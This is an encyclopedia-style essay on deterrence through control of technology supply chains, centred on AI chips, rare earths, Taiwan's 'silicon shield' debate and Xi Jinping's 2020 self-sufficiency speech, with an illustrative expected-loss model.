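# Deterrence through control of technology supply chains, and the role of perceived self-sufficiency

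## How control of a supply could deter an attack

Deterrence through control of technology supply chains means trying to keep another state from attacking, or from other hostile acts, by being able to cut off something that state needs. It relies on chokepoints, which are steps in a supply chain that one state or a few firms control and that others cannot replace for years. The debate centers on two sets of chokepoints. The United States and its allies control most of what goes into AI chips, the processors that train and run AI models. The most advanced of these chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which China claims. China refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of seventeen metals. A few of these metals are essential for the strong magnets that missiles, fighter aircraft and electric cars need.

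A government deciding whether to attack acts on the harm it expects from losing a supply, which may differ from the harm the loss would actually do. A state that believes it can make its own chips expects little harm from a chip embargo, and if it is wrong, it may not find out until the embargo begins. Self-sufficiency is the share of its needs for a good that a state could meet without foreign supply of the good or of the inputs and machines needed to make it. Perceived self-sufficiency is what the state, or its rival, believes that share to be.

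The holder is the state that controls a chokepoint, and the target is the state that depends on it. In a cut-off, the holder denies the target the technology by banning sales outright, withholding licences or disabling equipment it has already sold.

### Deterring and compelling

Deterrence means keeping another state from doing something by making it expect to lose more than it would gain. Compellence means using a threat or actual harm to make another state start something, or undo something it has done. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and traced the difference to timing and initiative. A state that deters sets up its threat and waits for the other side to move, while a state that compels has to move first and often has to keep up the harm until the other side gives way. It therefore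 needs a form of harm that it can tolerate for that long.

Cutting off supplies suits compellence well, as one of Schelling's examples shows. In June 1945 French forces were occupying the Aosta Valley in northern Italy, against Allied plans, and had announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew. The army depended completely on those supplies, and the threat worked. Schelling valued the method because it put pressure on the French without giving them anyone to fight.

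The French army was just as dependent on American supplies when it entered the valley, but this did not deter it, presumably because de Gaulle did not expect Truman to withhold them. Dependence deters an act only if the target realizes beforehand that the act could lead to a loss of supplies.

Compellence in general has a mediocre record. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), a guide for military practitioners, cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who concluded from five empirical studies that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. The success rate of deterrence is harder to estimate, because when no attack occurs, nobody can be sure that one would have occurred otherwise.

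Deterrence takes three forms. In deterrence by punishment, a state threatens to harm a rival if it acts. In deterrence by denial, the state convinces its rival that the act will fail. Biddle treats both as standard and cites NATO in the Cold War as a case that combined them, since NATO threatened to use nuclear weapons both to punish a Soviet invasion and to defeat it. Writers on trade and interdependence add deterrence by dependence, in which a state makes its rival too dependent on it to act.

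The holder of a chokepoint can use it to deter in any of the three ways. It can deter by punishment, threatening to cut off supply after an attack. It can deter by denial, withholding chips or magnets now so that the rival's weapons are worse and an attack is less likely to succeed. Or it can deter by dependence, continuing to sell so that the rival has a great deal to lose. Denial and dependence conflict, since the holder cannot withhold a good and also keep the rival dependent on it. Punishment also requires the holder to have something left to withhold. Schelling compared the power to hurt with the taking of hostages, and Biddle points out that a captor who kills the hostage has nothing left to bargain with. Similarly, a holder that has already stopped all sales can offer to resume them but can no longer threaten to stop.

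Dependence also differs from a threat of punishment, which someone must carry out. If the attack itself would destroy the supply, the attacker would lose it even if nobody retaliated. This is in large part why the "silicon shield", the claim that the world's dependence on Taiwan's chips protects Taiwan from attack, is persuasive.

### Where the idea comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the first systematic account of trade dependence as a source of power in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He observed that both sides gain from trade and would lose those gains if it stopped. A state therefore has influence over a partner when an interruption would hurt the partner more, and it can arrange its trade to gain such influence, for example by buying from small countries that have no other market of the same size. Hirschman called this the influence effect, and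 his main case was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe in the 1930s. The economist Barry Eichengreen wrote in a 2026 column that the book "sank like a stone" and received one brief summary in the leading American political science journal. It is now a founding text of geoeconomics, the study of how states use economic means for strategic ends.

Hirschman wrote about dependence between pairs of countries. Farrell and Newman (2019) extend the argument to networks in *Weaponised interdependence*. They describe the world economy as nodes (banks, firms, exchanges) joined by ties, and argue that such networks tend to grow lopsided. New members connect to nodes that already have many ties, a service often becomes more useful as more people use it, and central nodes learn faster because more business passes through them. Eventually a few hubs carry most of the traffic, and it is hard for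 any member to leave them on its own. Their best example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. In 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016, some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries did, and they sent over 6.5 billion messages a year.

A state with authority over one of these hubs can use it as a weapon in two ways, according to Farrell and Newman, though nobody built the hubs for that purpose. It can read what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, and it can shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. They say the state needs both physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and laws and agencies capable of giving the order. The United States, together with its allies, met both conditions in financial messaging. On the internet, it could oblige American hubs to hand over information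 but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries out. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Daniel Drezner (2020) summarizes the concept as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage over others in a contained system".

It is uncertain how far this applies to chips and metals. Farrell and Newman list the power to "deter unwanted actions" among the uses of a hub, but their two detailed cases are finance and the internet, and they offer only anecdotal evidence for supply chains. They also exclude commodities with many suppliers from their argument. Physical goods are easier to replace than a payment network, since one determined state can pay to copy a factory, whereas a bank cannot replace SWIFT unless thousands of other banks move with it. A state can also stockpile magnets, which it cannot do with payment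 messages.

For goods, it makes sense to judge whether a step in the supply chain is a chokepoint by four properties. The first is concentration, because a target cut off by a holder with only a third of the market can buy from someone else. The second is that the good has no substitute, even an inferior one. The third is that products downstream depend on it. Even a cheap part can be a chokepoint if expensive products stop working without it. The fourth is that rebuilding the step elsewhere takes years, because otherwise the threat would soon lose its force.

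### The two supply chains

An AI chip begins as a design. Nvidia, AMD and a few other American firms design most of the leading AI chips but own no chip factories. Their engineers use design software that lays out billions of transistors and checks that the circuit will work. Three suppliers dominate that software: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a German-owned firm based largely in the United States.

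Lithography then uses light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes machines that print with it. American and Japanese firms make most of the other advanced tools, which lay down, etch and inspect the layers. Very few companies run factories that use this machinery to fabricate leading-edge chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced processors, followed by Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States.

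An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. Most HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Packaging joins the processor and memory so closely that they work as one part. TSMC also does much of this packaging, mainly in Taiwan.

Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, counts more than a thousand steps in making chips and judges that any country, including the United States, would find it extremely hard to bring them all home. About a tenth of the world's chipmaking capacity was in the United States at the time, and Khan warned that if a crisis cut American designers off from foreign factories, they would lose the ability to produce the most advanced chips. A coalition controls this supply chain, and Khan names Japan, the Netherlands,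 Taiwan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Germany as its main members besides the United States.

Restricted technology can get past a coalition's export controls. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was the Western arrangement to deny military technology to the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a 2025 history of CoCom, recounts that in 1987 American analysts found unexpectedly quiet propellers on Soviet submarines. Investigators traced them to milling machinery that a Japanese firm, Toshiba, and a Norwegian one, Kongsberg, had sold in breach of the rules. For chips, the United States can partly remedy this problem by extending its own law to goods that foreigners make with American tools or software, which Khan lists among the available controls. This reduces the need for allies' consent but not their resentment. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*,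 such extraterritorial controls created political crises in American alliances during the Cold War.

The rare earth chain is shorter. Miners dig and concentrate the ore. China produces more than half of the world's output, and the United States, Australia and Myanmar are among the other producers. Separation is the hardest step because the seventeen elements are chemically so alike. A plant has to dissolve the concentrate in acid and pass it through hundreds of stages of solvent, each of which separates the elements only slightly. China does most of the world's separation, and nearly all of it for the heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium, that let a magnet keep its strength when hot. Smelters, mostly in China, then turn the separated oxides into metal. Magnet makers alloy the metal with iron and boron, grind it to powder, press it in a magnetic field and bake it. China makes the great majority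 of these magnets, and Japan makes most of the rest.

The chip and rare earth chains have different strengths when judged by the four properties. Know-how protects the chip chain. Only one company makes EUV machines, because nobody else has managed to build them. Other countries know how to separate rare earths, and several have the ore, but they lack the plants, the trained staff and a price at which a plant can survive Chinese competition. But nearly the whole rare earth chain is under one government, so Beijing can order a cut-off without anyone else's agreement. The two chains are also linked, because the machines that make chips contain rare earth magnets.

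### The calculation

Suppose a target is considering an attack and expects that the holder may respond with a cut-off. It holds back if

p × L > B

where p is the chance it assigns to a cut-off, L the loss it expects from one, and B what it expects to gain by acting. The gain already allows for the chance that the attack fails, so deterrence by denial works by lowering B, and deterrence by punishment by raising p or L. The expected loss breaks down further:

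L = (1 − s) × D × (T − K)

Here s is how self-sufficient the target believes it is, from 0 (it can make nothing itself) to 1 (it can make everything). D is the harm per month of going entirely without the good. T is how many months the target would need to find substitutes, and K is how many months its stocks would last. If the stocks outlast the search, the loss is zero.

In an invented example, D = 10, T = 24, K = 6, p = 0.5 and B = 60, with harm and gain in the same arbitrary unit. Stocks run out 18 months before substitutes arrive, so a target with no production of its own would lose 180 units.

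| Self-sufficiency (s) | Loss from a cut-off (L) | Expected loss (p × L) | Compared with a gain of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, as believed | 180 | 90 | The target holds back |
| 0.5, as believed | 90 | 45 | The target acts |
| 0.1, the truth | 162 | 81 | It should have held back |

If a target believes s = 0.5 when the true value is 0.1, it attacks and ends up, on average, 21 units worse off than if it had not. In this example, deterrence fails once the target believes that s is above 1/3, which is well short of self-sufficiency. Stocks can also weaken deterrence. With no domestic production at all, raising K from 6 months to 12 lowers the expected loss to 60, the level below which deterrence fails.

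The formula makes several simplifications, most of which favour the holder. For example, it assumes that the cut-off lasts until the target finds substitutes. A target that expected to win quickly and see trade resume within a year would count only six months of losses after its stocks ran out. Its expected loss would be 30, so it would attack even if it made nothing at home.

It also assumes that harm arrives at a steady rate. Schelling thought it did not in a blockade, where cutting off supplies "does little the first day and not much more the second". The same applies to chips. A factory stops when it runs out of magnets, but a chip already in a data centre goes on computing after a cut-off, so the first effect is to halt the growth of a country's compute, its total processing power for AI. The loss mounts as the installed chips age, which happens fast. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial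 Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, contrasts AI processors, which newer generations quickly displace, with the optical fibre of the 1990s, which stayed useful long after the telecoms crash.

A third simplification is that p leaves out the chance of a cut-off if the target does not act. The target is restrained by how much acting raises the chance of a cut-off. Suppose it already puts that chance at 0.3 even if it behaves well, because it thinks the holder means to cut it off sooner or later. Acting then adds only 0.2, and 0.2 × 180 is 36, which is too little to deter it. For the threat to work, the target must also believe the holder's promise to keep selling if it does not act.

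### Four beliefs

Every term on the left of the inequality is something the target believes. The political scientist Karl Mueller, whom Biddle quotes, says that deterrence "happens in the mind of the potential aggressor". The decision therefore depends on perceived control. Actual control, meaning what a cut-off would in fact do, does not directly affect the decision, and its effects appear afterwards. Perceived control consists of four separate beliefs, because each side has a view of its own dependence and of the other's.

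The target's view of its own dependence determines L. That view combines guesses about output, stocks and how long substitutes would take, any of which can be wrong. It is easy to count the wrong thing. A country that makes half of its own chips on imported machines is not half self-sufficient if those machines need foreign parts and engineers to keep running. Of the first large round of Chinese chip subsidies that Khan describes, 65 percent went to factories and only 8 percent to equipment and materials. Such spending raises apparent self-sufficiency much faster than actual self-sufficiency.

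The holder's view of its own dependence affects p, because a cut-off invites retaliation and each side here controls one supply chain and depends on the other. An American president who thinks the country's arms factories could not last six months without Chinese magnets will hesitate to stop the flow of chips. One who is confident that the country could withstand retaliation can threaten more credibly, which raises p, but only if the target notices that confidence. The target's view of the holder's dependence therefore matters too. If Beijing is convinced that Washington cannot do without magnets, it will put p low however resolute Washington feels.

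Credibility depends on more than supply. *What Deters and Why*, a RAND study for the US Army by Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, organises the requirements of deterrence around three questions: how strongly the aggressor is motivated, how clear the defender has been about what it will defend, and how credible the defender's threat is. The first corresponds to B and the other two to p. If B is large enough, no chokepoint will deter the attack, and Biddle observes that determination to gain or keep what is at stake usually decides such contests more than raw power does.

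The last belief is the holder's view of the target's dependence. It does not appear in the inequality, but it affects whether the holder relies on the chokepoint, perhaps instead of ships and missiles. A holder that overestimates the target's dependence will trust a deterrent that does not exist. Even a holder that estimates it correctly can be wrong about whether the target will attack. In the example above, such a holder would put the target's self-sufficiency at 0.1, calculate that the target expects to lose 81 and gain 60 by attacking, and conclude that it was safe. The target would still attack, because it believes its self-sufficiency is 0.5.

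## The view that shared dependence on Taiwan's chips prevents war

Critics suspect that Taiwan's trust in its "silicon shield" is misplaced. The journalist Craig Addison coined the term in a newspaper article in 2000. People still use it, but the argument behind it has changed.

### Two versions of the shield

Addison argued that the United States would fight for Taiwan to "protect its supply of information technology products from Chinese aggression", just as it had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991 to protect the supply of oil. Denny Roy of the East-West Center quotes the passage in a 2025 article for Asia Times. This version of the argument requires the United States, but not China, to depend on Taiwan's chips, because the factories protect the island only by making American intervention more likely.

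In the later version, China itself depends on Taiwan. Roy estimates that it gets about a third of its semiconductors there, and the fighting alone would probably interrupt that supply. CNA's *台灣護國「矽盾」成就 芬蘭國家廣播公司走訪報導* (2026), a dispatch from Taiwan's national news agency, relays a Finnish broadcaster's account of the argument that Taiwan has over 90 percent of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips, and that foreign reliance on it makes the consequences of using force worse for China.

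Addison's comparison with Kuwait has weaknesses. Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, and McCallion (2022), in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*, argues that a war with China would harm the United States far more than losing its chip supply. Oil also survives a war better than chip factories do. Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of Kuwaiti wells, and crews had put out all the fires before the end of 1991. Replacing Taiwan's lost chip capacity would take years, according to *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, an explainer from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. A US president who went to war to protect the chip supply might well lose it anyway.

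These are reasons why the United States should not fight for chips, but Beijing might still expect it to. American politicians, however, have given Beijing reason to doubt that it would. Roy notes that President Trump accuses Taiwan of stealing the American chip business and does not seem to regard the island as a strategic asset. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, then a Republican presidential candidate, suggested abandoning Taiwan once the United States no longer needed its chips. His suggestion follows Addison's logic, because if the United States protects Taiwan out of dependence on its chips, that reason disappears when the dependence ends.

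### What captured factories would be worth

The later version has a different problem. If China needs Taiwan's chips, it might attack in order to get the factories. In terms of the earlier inequality, the gain from an attack then has two parts: U, the value Beijing places on unification itself, and V, the value of captured factories. Beijing holds back if

p × L > U + V

Suppose the expected loss on the left is 90, U is 60 and V is 40. Beijing attacks, because it expects to gain 100. If it learns that the factories would be worthless to it, V falls to zero and it holds back.

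In *The Chain of Peace* (2026), the political scientists Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten argue that V is close to zero. They point out that a TSMC that needed only Taiwanese inputs would tempt China to invade, since China could seize the factories, run them and reach the technological frontier in one step. Japan conquered the oil fields of what is now Indonesia in the Second World War by similar logic, since holding the territory was enough to control the oil. TSMC's factories, however, can't run without foreign supplies. They need American design software, Japanese specialty chemicals and ASML's EUV machines, which in turn depend on light sources from TRUMPF and optics from Zeiss, both German firms.

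In this view, the whole chip supply network deters China, not just TSMC. Pham and Scholten call this network a "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together. They quote Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying that "nobody can control TSMC by force".

Pham and Scholten also warn that the testudo would break if the United States and Europe fell out. Their own account suggests that it is sturdier than that, at least for making captured factories useless. If every input is essential, a single firm or government could stop production by refusing to supply its input, unless China found a substitute. A split would matter more for the rest of the punishment, such as a wider trade embargo, which needs many participants to be effective.

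Pham and Scholten concede that the network deters a full-scale invasion best, and that China could instead choose a blockade or pressure short of war. China's inability to run the factories would matter little in a blockade, because Beijing would not be trying to run them.

### Evidence from past crises

Pham and Scholten tested the general claim in a peer-reviewed article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026). Economists have long argued that trade discourages war because war destroys trade. Some realists, who see states as competing for security above all, reply that a state which expects its trade to decline may fight before that happens. An earlier conference version, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), argues that both camps look at how much states trade and overlook what they trade. It adds a variable for the foreign inputs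 to traded goods. Most earlier studies of interdependence and conflict used total exports and imports of finished goods, according to *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute.

The theory predicts that trade in complex supply chains deters escalation much more strongly than other trade, because a conqueror cannot seize the foreign inputs to strategic goods. The 2026 article tests this by applying qualitative comparative analysis to international crises to examine which ones escalated. It then illustrates the mechanism with a case study of the chip industry's role in relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. The article concludes that complex supply chains on the whole promote peace, and that bringing production home can unintentionally undermine it.

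Qualitative comparative analysis (QCA) looks for conditions, or combinations of them, that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome. Ide and Mello (2022) describe the steps in *QCA in International Relations*. The researcher first codes each case as in or out of a category, or gives it a score between zero and one for partial membership. The researcher then assigns each case to a row of a truth table, which lists every possible combination of conditions (four rows for two conditions, 32 for five). Combinations that reliably go with the outcome count as sufficient, and software reduces them to the simplest description that fits.

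An invented example with 60 crises and two conditions shows how a result in favour of the theory could come about.

| Depends on foreign inputs | Trades heavily | Crises | Did not escalate | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Yes | No | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 11 | 0.55 |
| No | No | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

Consistency is the share of a row's crises that stayed peaceful. If the researcher accepts rows with a consistency of at least 0.8, the first two pass. They differ only in the volume of trade, so that condition drops out, and dependence on foreign inputs is enough by itself for a crisis to stay peaceful. Coverage is the share of all peaceful crises that this condition accounts for. Of the 39 crises that stayed peaceful, 18 fall in the first two rows, so coverage is 0.46.

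Such results can depend on a few coding decisions. If the researcher judged that two more crises in the second row had escalated, the row's consistency would fall to 0.7 and it would fail. The researcher would then conclude that foreign inputs keep the peace only in combination with heavy trade. Ide and Mello reviewed 43 international relations studies that used the method and found most of them to be of high quality, but urged researchers to do more robustness checks and be more open about how they reached their results.

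Even a robust result would show only which combinations of conditions go with peace, not how much a given degree of dependence lowers the risk of war. A study of crises also leaves out cases where deterrence worked so well that no crisis arose. Causation may also run the other way, because firms prefer to spread production across countries they expect to stay at peace. The most intricate chip supply chains are recent, so few if any past crises involved an aggressor that stood to lose anything comparable. The study makes it more plausible that the kind of trade matters, but it provides little evidence about whether chips would restrain Beijing over Taiwan.

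### The proposal to disable the factories

"Broken Nest", a 2021 article by Jared McKinney and Peter Harris in the US Army War College's journal, made the more drastic proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chipmaking machinery if China invaded. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, says the idea came partly from Addison's shield and partly from a Chinese science fiction series, *The Three-Body Problem*. In the novels, humans hold off an alien invasion by threatening to reveal the location of both worlds to the rest of the universe, which would doom them both. Taiwan's threat would likewise hurt both sides if carried out, and both threats are hard to make credible.

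Critics objected first that Beijing wanted Taiwan long before anyone made chips there, so chips could not affect its decision. McKinney replies that China has had this aim for 75 years without invading, because the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. In McKinney's view, chips have become part of that calculation over the past 25 years, and expecting to capture them would tip it towards war. This answers the claim that chips are irrelevant, but it does not show that they matter much.

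Others objected to the damage that destroying TSMC would do. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, said in 2023 that it would cost the world economy two trillion dollars in the first year. McKinney answers that an invasion would do enormous damage anyway, and that Flournoy's position implies buying advanced chips from occupied Taiwan. Another objection is that destruction would lock in the worst outcome. McKinney responds that this is the purpose, since a deterrent is stronger when nobody can undo it.

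That reply is sound, but it covers only the period before an invasion. Once Chinese troops had landed, Taiwan's leaders would have to destroy their country's main industry for no military gain, and their own people would bear much of the loss. Beijing could reasonably wonder whether they would do it.

The proposal also caused trouble between Taiwan and the United States. Chinese-linked sources spread the story that Washington planned to "blow up TSMC", usually without mentioning that this would follow a Chinese invasion. McKinney calls this disinformation and stresses that the original plan left the decision to Taiwan's leaders. But the story had some basis in American statements. Roy recalls that Elbridge Colby, who became under secretary of defense for policy in 2025, said in 2023 that the United States should destroy TSMC's facilities if China took the island. Taiwan's defence minister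 said publicly that Taiwan would not allow it.

The last objection was that nobody needs to destroy the factories, because China could not run them without foreign parts and support. Taiwan's security chief said so in 2022, and CFR and McCallion agree. McCallion adds that fighting might damage the plants and that an occupier would struggle to keep TSMC's engineers. McKinney rejects this view, which is essentially the testudo argument, because telling Beijing that the machines will be left intact almost invites it to take them, and Chinese engineers would probably find a good enough solution with time. McKinney points out that they had already surprised many observers with what they achieved using deep ultraviolet lithography, the generation of machines before EUV.

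Nobody has tried to run a captured leading-edge factory, so there is no direct evidence of whether it can be done. China's success with older machines is only a partial precedent, because foreign firms had sold it those machines in working order. The two sides are also partly discussing different periods. The factories could stand idle for years after an invasion, as Pham and Scholten expect, and still be useful to China later. A government that thinks about unification in decades might accept that delay, and V would then be small but not zero.

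### Switching the machines off from abroad

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could shut down its EUV machines remotely and that the Dutch government had rehearsed doing so. According to McKinney, Taiwan's technology minister implied that the machines in Taiwan could receive such a command over the internet. McKinney prefers this method to physical destruction because it could disable all the machines almost at once, with less risk of an accident, and because the involvement of a foreign company and its government makes the threat more believable. It would also spare Taiwan's leaders from having to ruin their own industry during a war.

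However, the command has to reach the machines. When McKinney wrote, fifteen fibre-optic cables connected Taiwan to the internet, and Chinese vessels had already cut the two serving the outlying island of Matsu, supposedly by accident. China could cut the rest before an invasion and combine this with jamming and cyberattacks. Satellites could carry the signal instead, but McKinney thought the service Taiwan was then acquiring from Eutelsat's OneWeb was inadequate. OneWeb's satellites do not pass data to one another as SpaceX's Starlink satellites do, which makes the service easier to jam.

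Cutting the cables would prevent only an immediate shut-off. The machines would still need parts and maintenance from abroad. Engineers could also design them to stop unless they regularly received permission to run. Cutting the cables would then disable the machines, but a broken connection in peacetime could also halt production.

A shut-off that ASML can reverse gives the Netherlands and Taiwan something to offer in negotiations, but by McKinney's own reasoning it deters less than wrecking the machines would, because Beijing may hope that ASML will eventually switch them back on.

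### Whether Beijing counts chips as a cost

All these schemes reduce V or raise L, but none affects U, the value Beijing places on unification. If U is 100 in the earlier example, Beijing attacks despite an expected loss of 90, whatever happens to the factories. The strongest objection to the silicon shield is that U may be that large.

McCallion argues that Beijing may accept enormous economic costs if it believes it is about to lose the chance of unification. CFR agrees that Taiwan's chips raise the cost of using force, but expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence. Roy offers two precedents. In the early 1980s many observers expected China to leave Hong Kong under British administration because the colony made money for it, but Beijing took the territory back in 1997 and began dismantling civil liberties there in 2020. In 1989 Beijing crushed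 the protests around Tiananmen Square in front of the international media and accepted the sanctions that followed.

In both cases, Beijing put political control above economic gain. But the losses involved were far smaller than those of a war over Taiwan, and China recovered Hong Kong without fighting. The cases therefore don't show whether some losses would be too great for Beijing to accept.

A survey of Chinese citizens also points to politics as the trigger. The Carter Center and Emory University polled 2,500 people from April to June 2026, according to *台灣正式宣布獨立？* (張, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. If Taiwan formally declared independence, 77 percent would favour attacking Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, and 59 percent would favour a naval blockade. Opposition to using force rose from 32 to 40 percent after Trump visited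 China in May. Analysts linked the rise to Trump's delay of a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan and his description of such sales as a bargaining chip. Ordinary citizens will not decide whether to go to war, but their opinions seem to have shifted with the political outlook for Taiwan while its importance as a chipmaker hardly changed.

Evidence that Chinese elites think about chips at all comes mostly from two writers. McKinney cites the economist Chen Wenling, who called in June 2022 for China to seize TSMC, and the columnist Chen Feng, who in December 2022 called Taiwan's chip industry a potential "springboard for China's economic transformation". McKinney concedes that such examples do not settle the matter, and they are even weaker in context. As McCallion quotes it, Chen Wenling's proposal was conditional on China facing sanctions like those on Russia. Chen Feng's column, judging by its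 title, was about the prospects for peaceful unification.

Both writers also treat the factories as something China could gain, and neither mentions losing them as a reason for restraint. Their remarks are better evidence that the chips tempt Beijing than that they deter it. This supports McKinney's case for threatening to disable the factories, but not the simpler belief that China would never endanger what it needs. Roy mentions a related theory that the race with the United States for advanced AI could make Taiwan's chips a decisive reason to attack.

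China's Taiwan Affairs Office responded to "Broken Nest" with a full-page rebuttal on its website. The threat may have worried officials, but they could also have published the rebuttal just because they saw a chance to set Taiwan against the United States. None of this shows how China's leaders weigh chips in private. Trump told Bloomberg in 2024 that China would hesitate to bombard Taiwan because it did not want to lose the chip plants, but this was an American's guess, and McKinney thinks it may be an overstatement.

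The two camps disagree less than their language suggests. McKinney claims only that the remote shut-off strengthens deterrence at the margin, and CFR calls chips a brake on hostilities but denies that they are a shield. Dependence on the chips could restrain Beijing if it were considering an attack that it could postpone. It would have much less effect if Beijing believed it was losing Taiwan for good. McKinney, Pham and Scholten agree that this restraint weakens as export controls tighten, because a war cannot deprive China of chips it already cannot buy.

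### What Taiwan believes

Taiwan's leaders present the chip industry as a reason for others to support the island. In September 2026, President Lai Ching-te described Taiwan as a trusted partner that keeps its promises to supply the world, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan's chip prowess built on democracy, Lai says* (2026). In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) reports that officials in Taipei tell the American foreign policy elite that "Taiwan is indispensable", and objects that protecting TSMC's factories cannot justify American intervention. This appeal is much closer to Addison's version of the shield than to "Broken Nest", because a government that advertises its reliability as a supplier will not readily threaten to wreck its own factories.

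Roy says the Taiwanese public believes that reliance on the island's chips helps protect it. As evidence, Roy points to Vice-Premier Cheng Li-chiun, who in October 2025 rejected an American suggestion that Taiwan move half its chip production to the United States. But Taiwan could have refused for economic reasons alone, since chips account for about 15 percent of its GDP.

Recent polls give little sign that people in Taiwan feel protected by its chip industry. In late May 2026, the Institute for National Defense and Security Research, a government-backed think tank in Taipei, asked 1,127 people about the best way to keep Taiwan secure. The Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reports that 44.9 percent chose building up Taiwan's own defences, 29.7 percent chose showing goodwill to China and 11.8 percent chose deeper defence cooperation with the United States. *More in Taiwan favour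 goodwill to Beijing over defence ties with US* (Zhang, 2026) also reports that self-reliance was the most popular answer. *外媒稱台灣沒抗敵意志？* (陶, 2026) reports that seven surveys by the same institute since 2021 have found about 70 percent of people willing to defend Taiwan.

McCallion made the most direct criticism of the silicon shield in 2022, writing that Taipei's belief in it had "likely contributed" to low defence spending and left Taiwan unprepared. Low spending coincided with that belief, but also with other possible causes, such as an expectation of American help or a reluctance to pay for weapons.

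Spending has since gone up. The cabinet has proposed about NT$1.12 trillion for defence in 2027, more than 3 percent of GDP. In a September 2026 poll by the Taiwan Inspiration Association, 68.8 percent of respondents supported spending at that level (李, 2026, *TIA民調》跨黨派破8成認中共威脅！近7成力挺國防預算破GDP3%*). Support was 94 percent among voters of the governing Democratic Progressive Party and 39 percent among those of the smaller Taiwan People's Party. It was 48 percent among voters of the Kuomintang, the main opposition party, which favours closer ties with China. Belief that chips protect Taiwan is unlikely to explain the gap between the two main parties, since both oppose giving up half of the industry. Taiwan might spend more if nobody believed in the shield, but the belief has not stopped the government from asking for a larger budget or most voters from supporting it.

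## The view that a state should make others depend on it and depend on no one

While supporters of the silicon shield hope that shared dependence will keep the peace, China's leaders want other countries to depend on China and China to depend on them as little as possible. Xi Jinping set out this aim on 10 April 2020 in *Major Issues Concerning China's Strategies for Mid-to-Long-Term Economic and Social Development*, a speech at a meeting of a Communist Party commission on the economy. The party journal *Qiushi* published the speech that November. In *Qiushi*'s *Accelerating the Formation of a New Development Dynamic* (2025), the party leadership of China's planning agency still traces the country's economic strategy to that meeting.

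### What Xi said

Xi already had reason to worry about supply chains. In 2018 Washington banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and within weeks ZTE stopped its main operations. The pandemic gave him another reason, although it also showed how fast Chinese industry could adapt. Daily capacity for face masks rose from 10 million to 500 million in a little over two months.

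Xi wanted China to extend its lead in industries where it was already strong, such as high-speed rail, electric power equipment, new energy and communications equipment, so that foreign producers would depend on it more. In fields that affect national security, he wanted China to build a domestic supply system that could run by itself "at critical moments". He also called for at least one alternative source for every important product, and for reserves of goods and production capacity. He did not mention rare earths in the speech, though they later became China's main weapon.

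Two English versions of the key passage differ in meaning. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, hosts one beside the Chinese text. The other is *Qiushi*'s official English edition, Xi (2021).

| | Chinese text | Version hosted by CSIS | Official English version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies to develop | "Assassin's mace", an idiom for a trump card | "assassin's mace" technologies | Technologies that give "a decisive advantage" |
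| Foreign production chains | Tighten their dependence on China | "tighten international production chains' dependence on China" | "deepen China's involvement in global industrial chains" |
| Who cuts off supply | Foreigners | China, "artificially cutting off supply to foreigners" | "other countries" |

The CSIS version wrongly has Xi planning to use supply cut-offs as a weapon, whereas the Chinese text is about deterring foreigners from using them against China. The official version is correct on this point but leaves out dependence on China, which makes the reasoning hard to follow, since mere involvement in world trade would not deter anyone. In *Chained to China* (2025), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, quotes a translation that is accurate on both points.

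Xi's stated purpose was therefore defensive, but the same capability has other uses. In January 2026 China restricted exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Gong (2026), in *China's Use of Economic Punishment*, notes that observers widely took this as punishment for the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Japan's possible role in a conflict over Taiwan. Japan had provoked the restrictions without cutting off any supply. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that translated Xi's speech, points out that he also condemned the "weaponization" of supply chains in it.

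### Why the two halves belong together

When other countries depend on Chinese goods, China can threaten to withhold them, and self-sufficiency makes it safer to carry out the threat. If China answered an American chip embargo by withholding magnets, Washington could respond by cutting off aircraft engines or design software. China would be less likely to withhold the magnets if it still needed those American goods.

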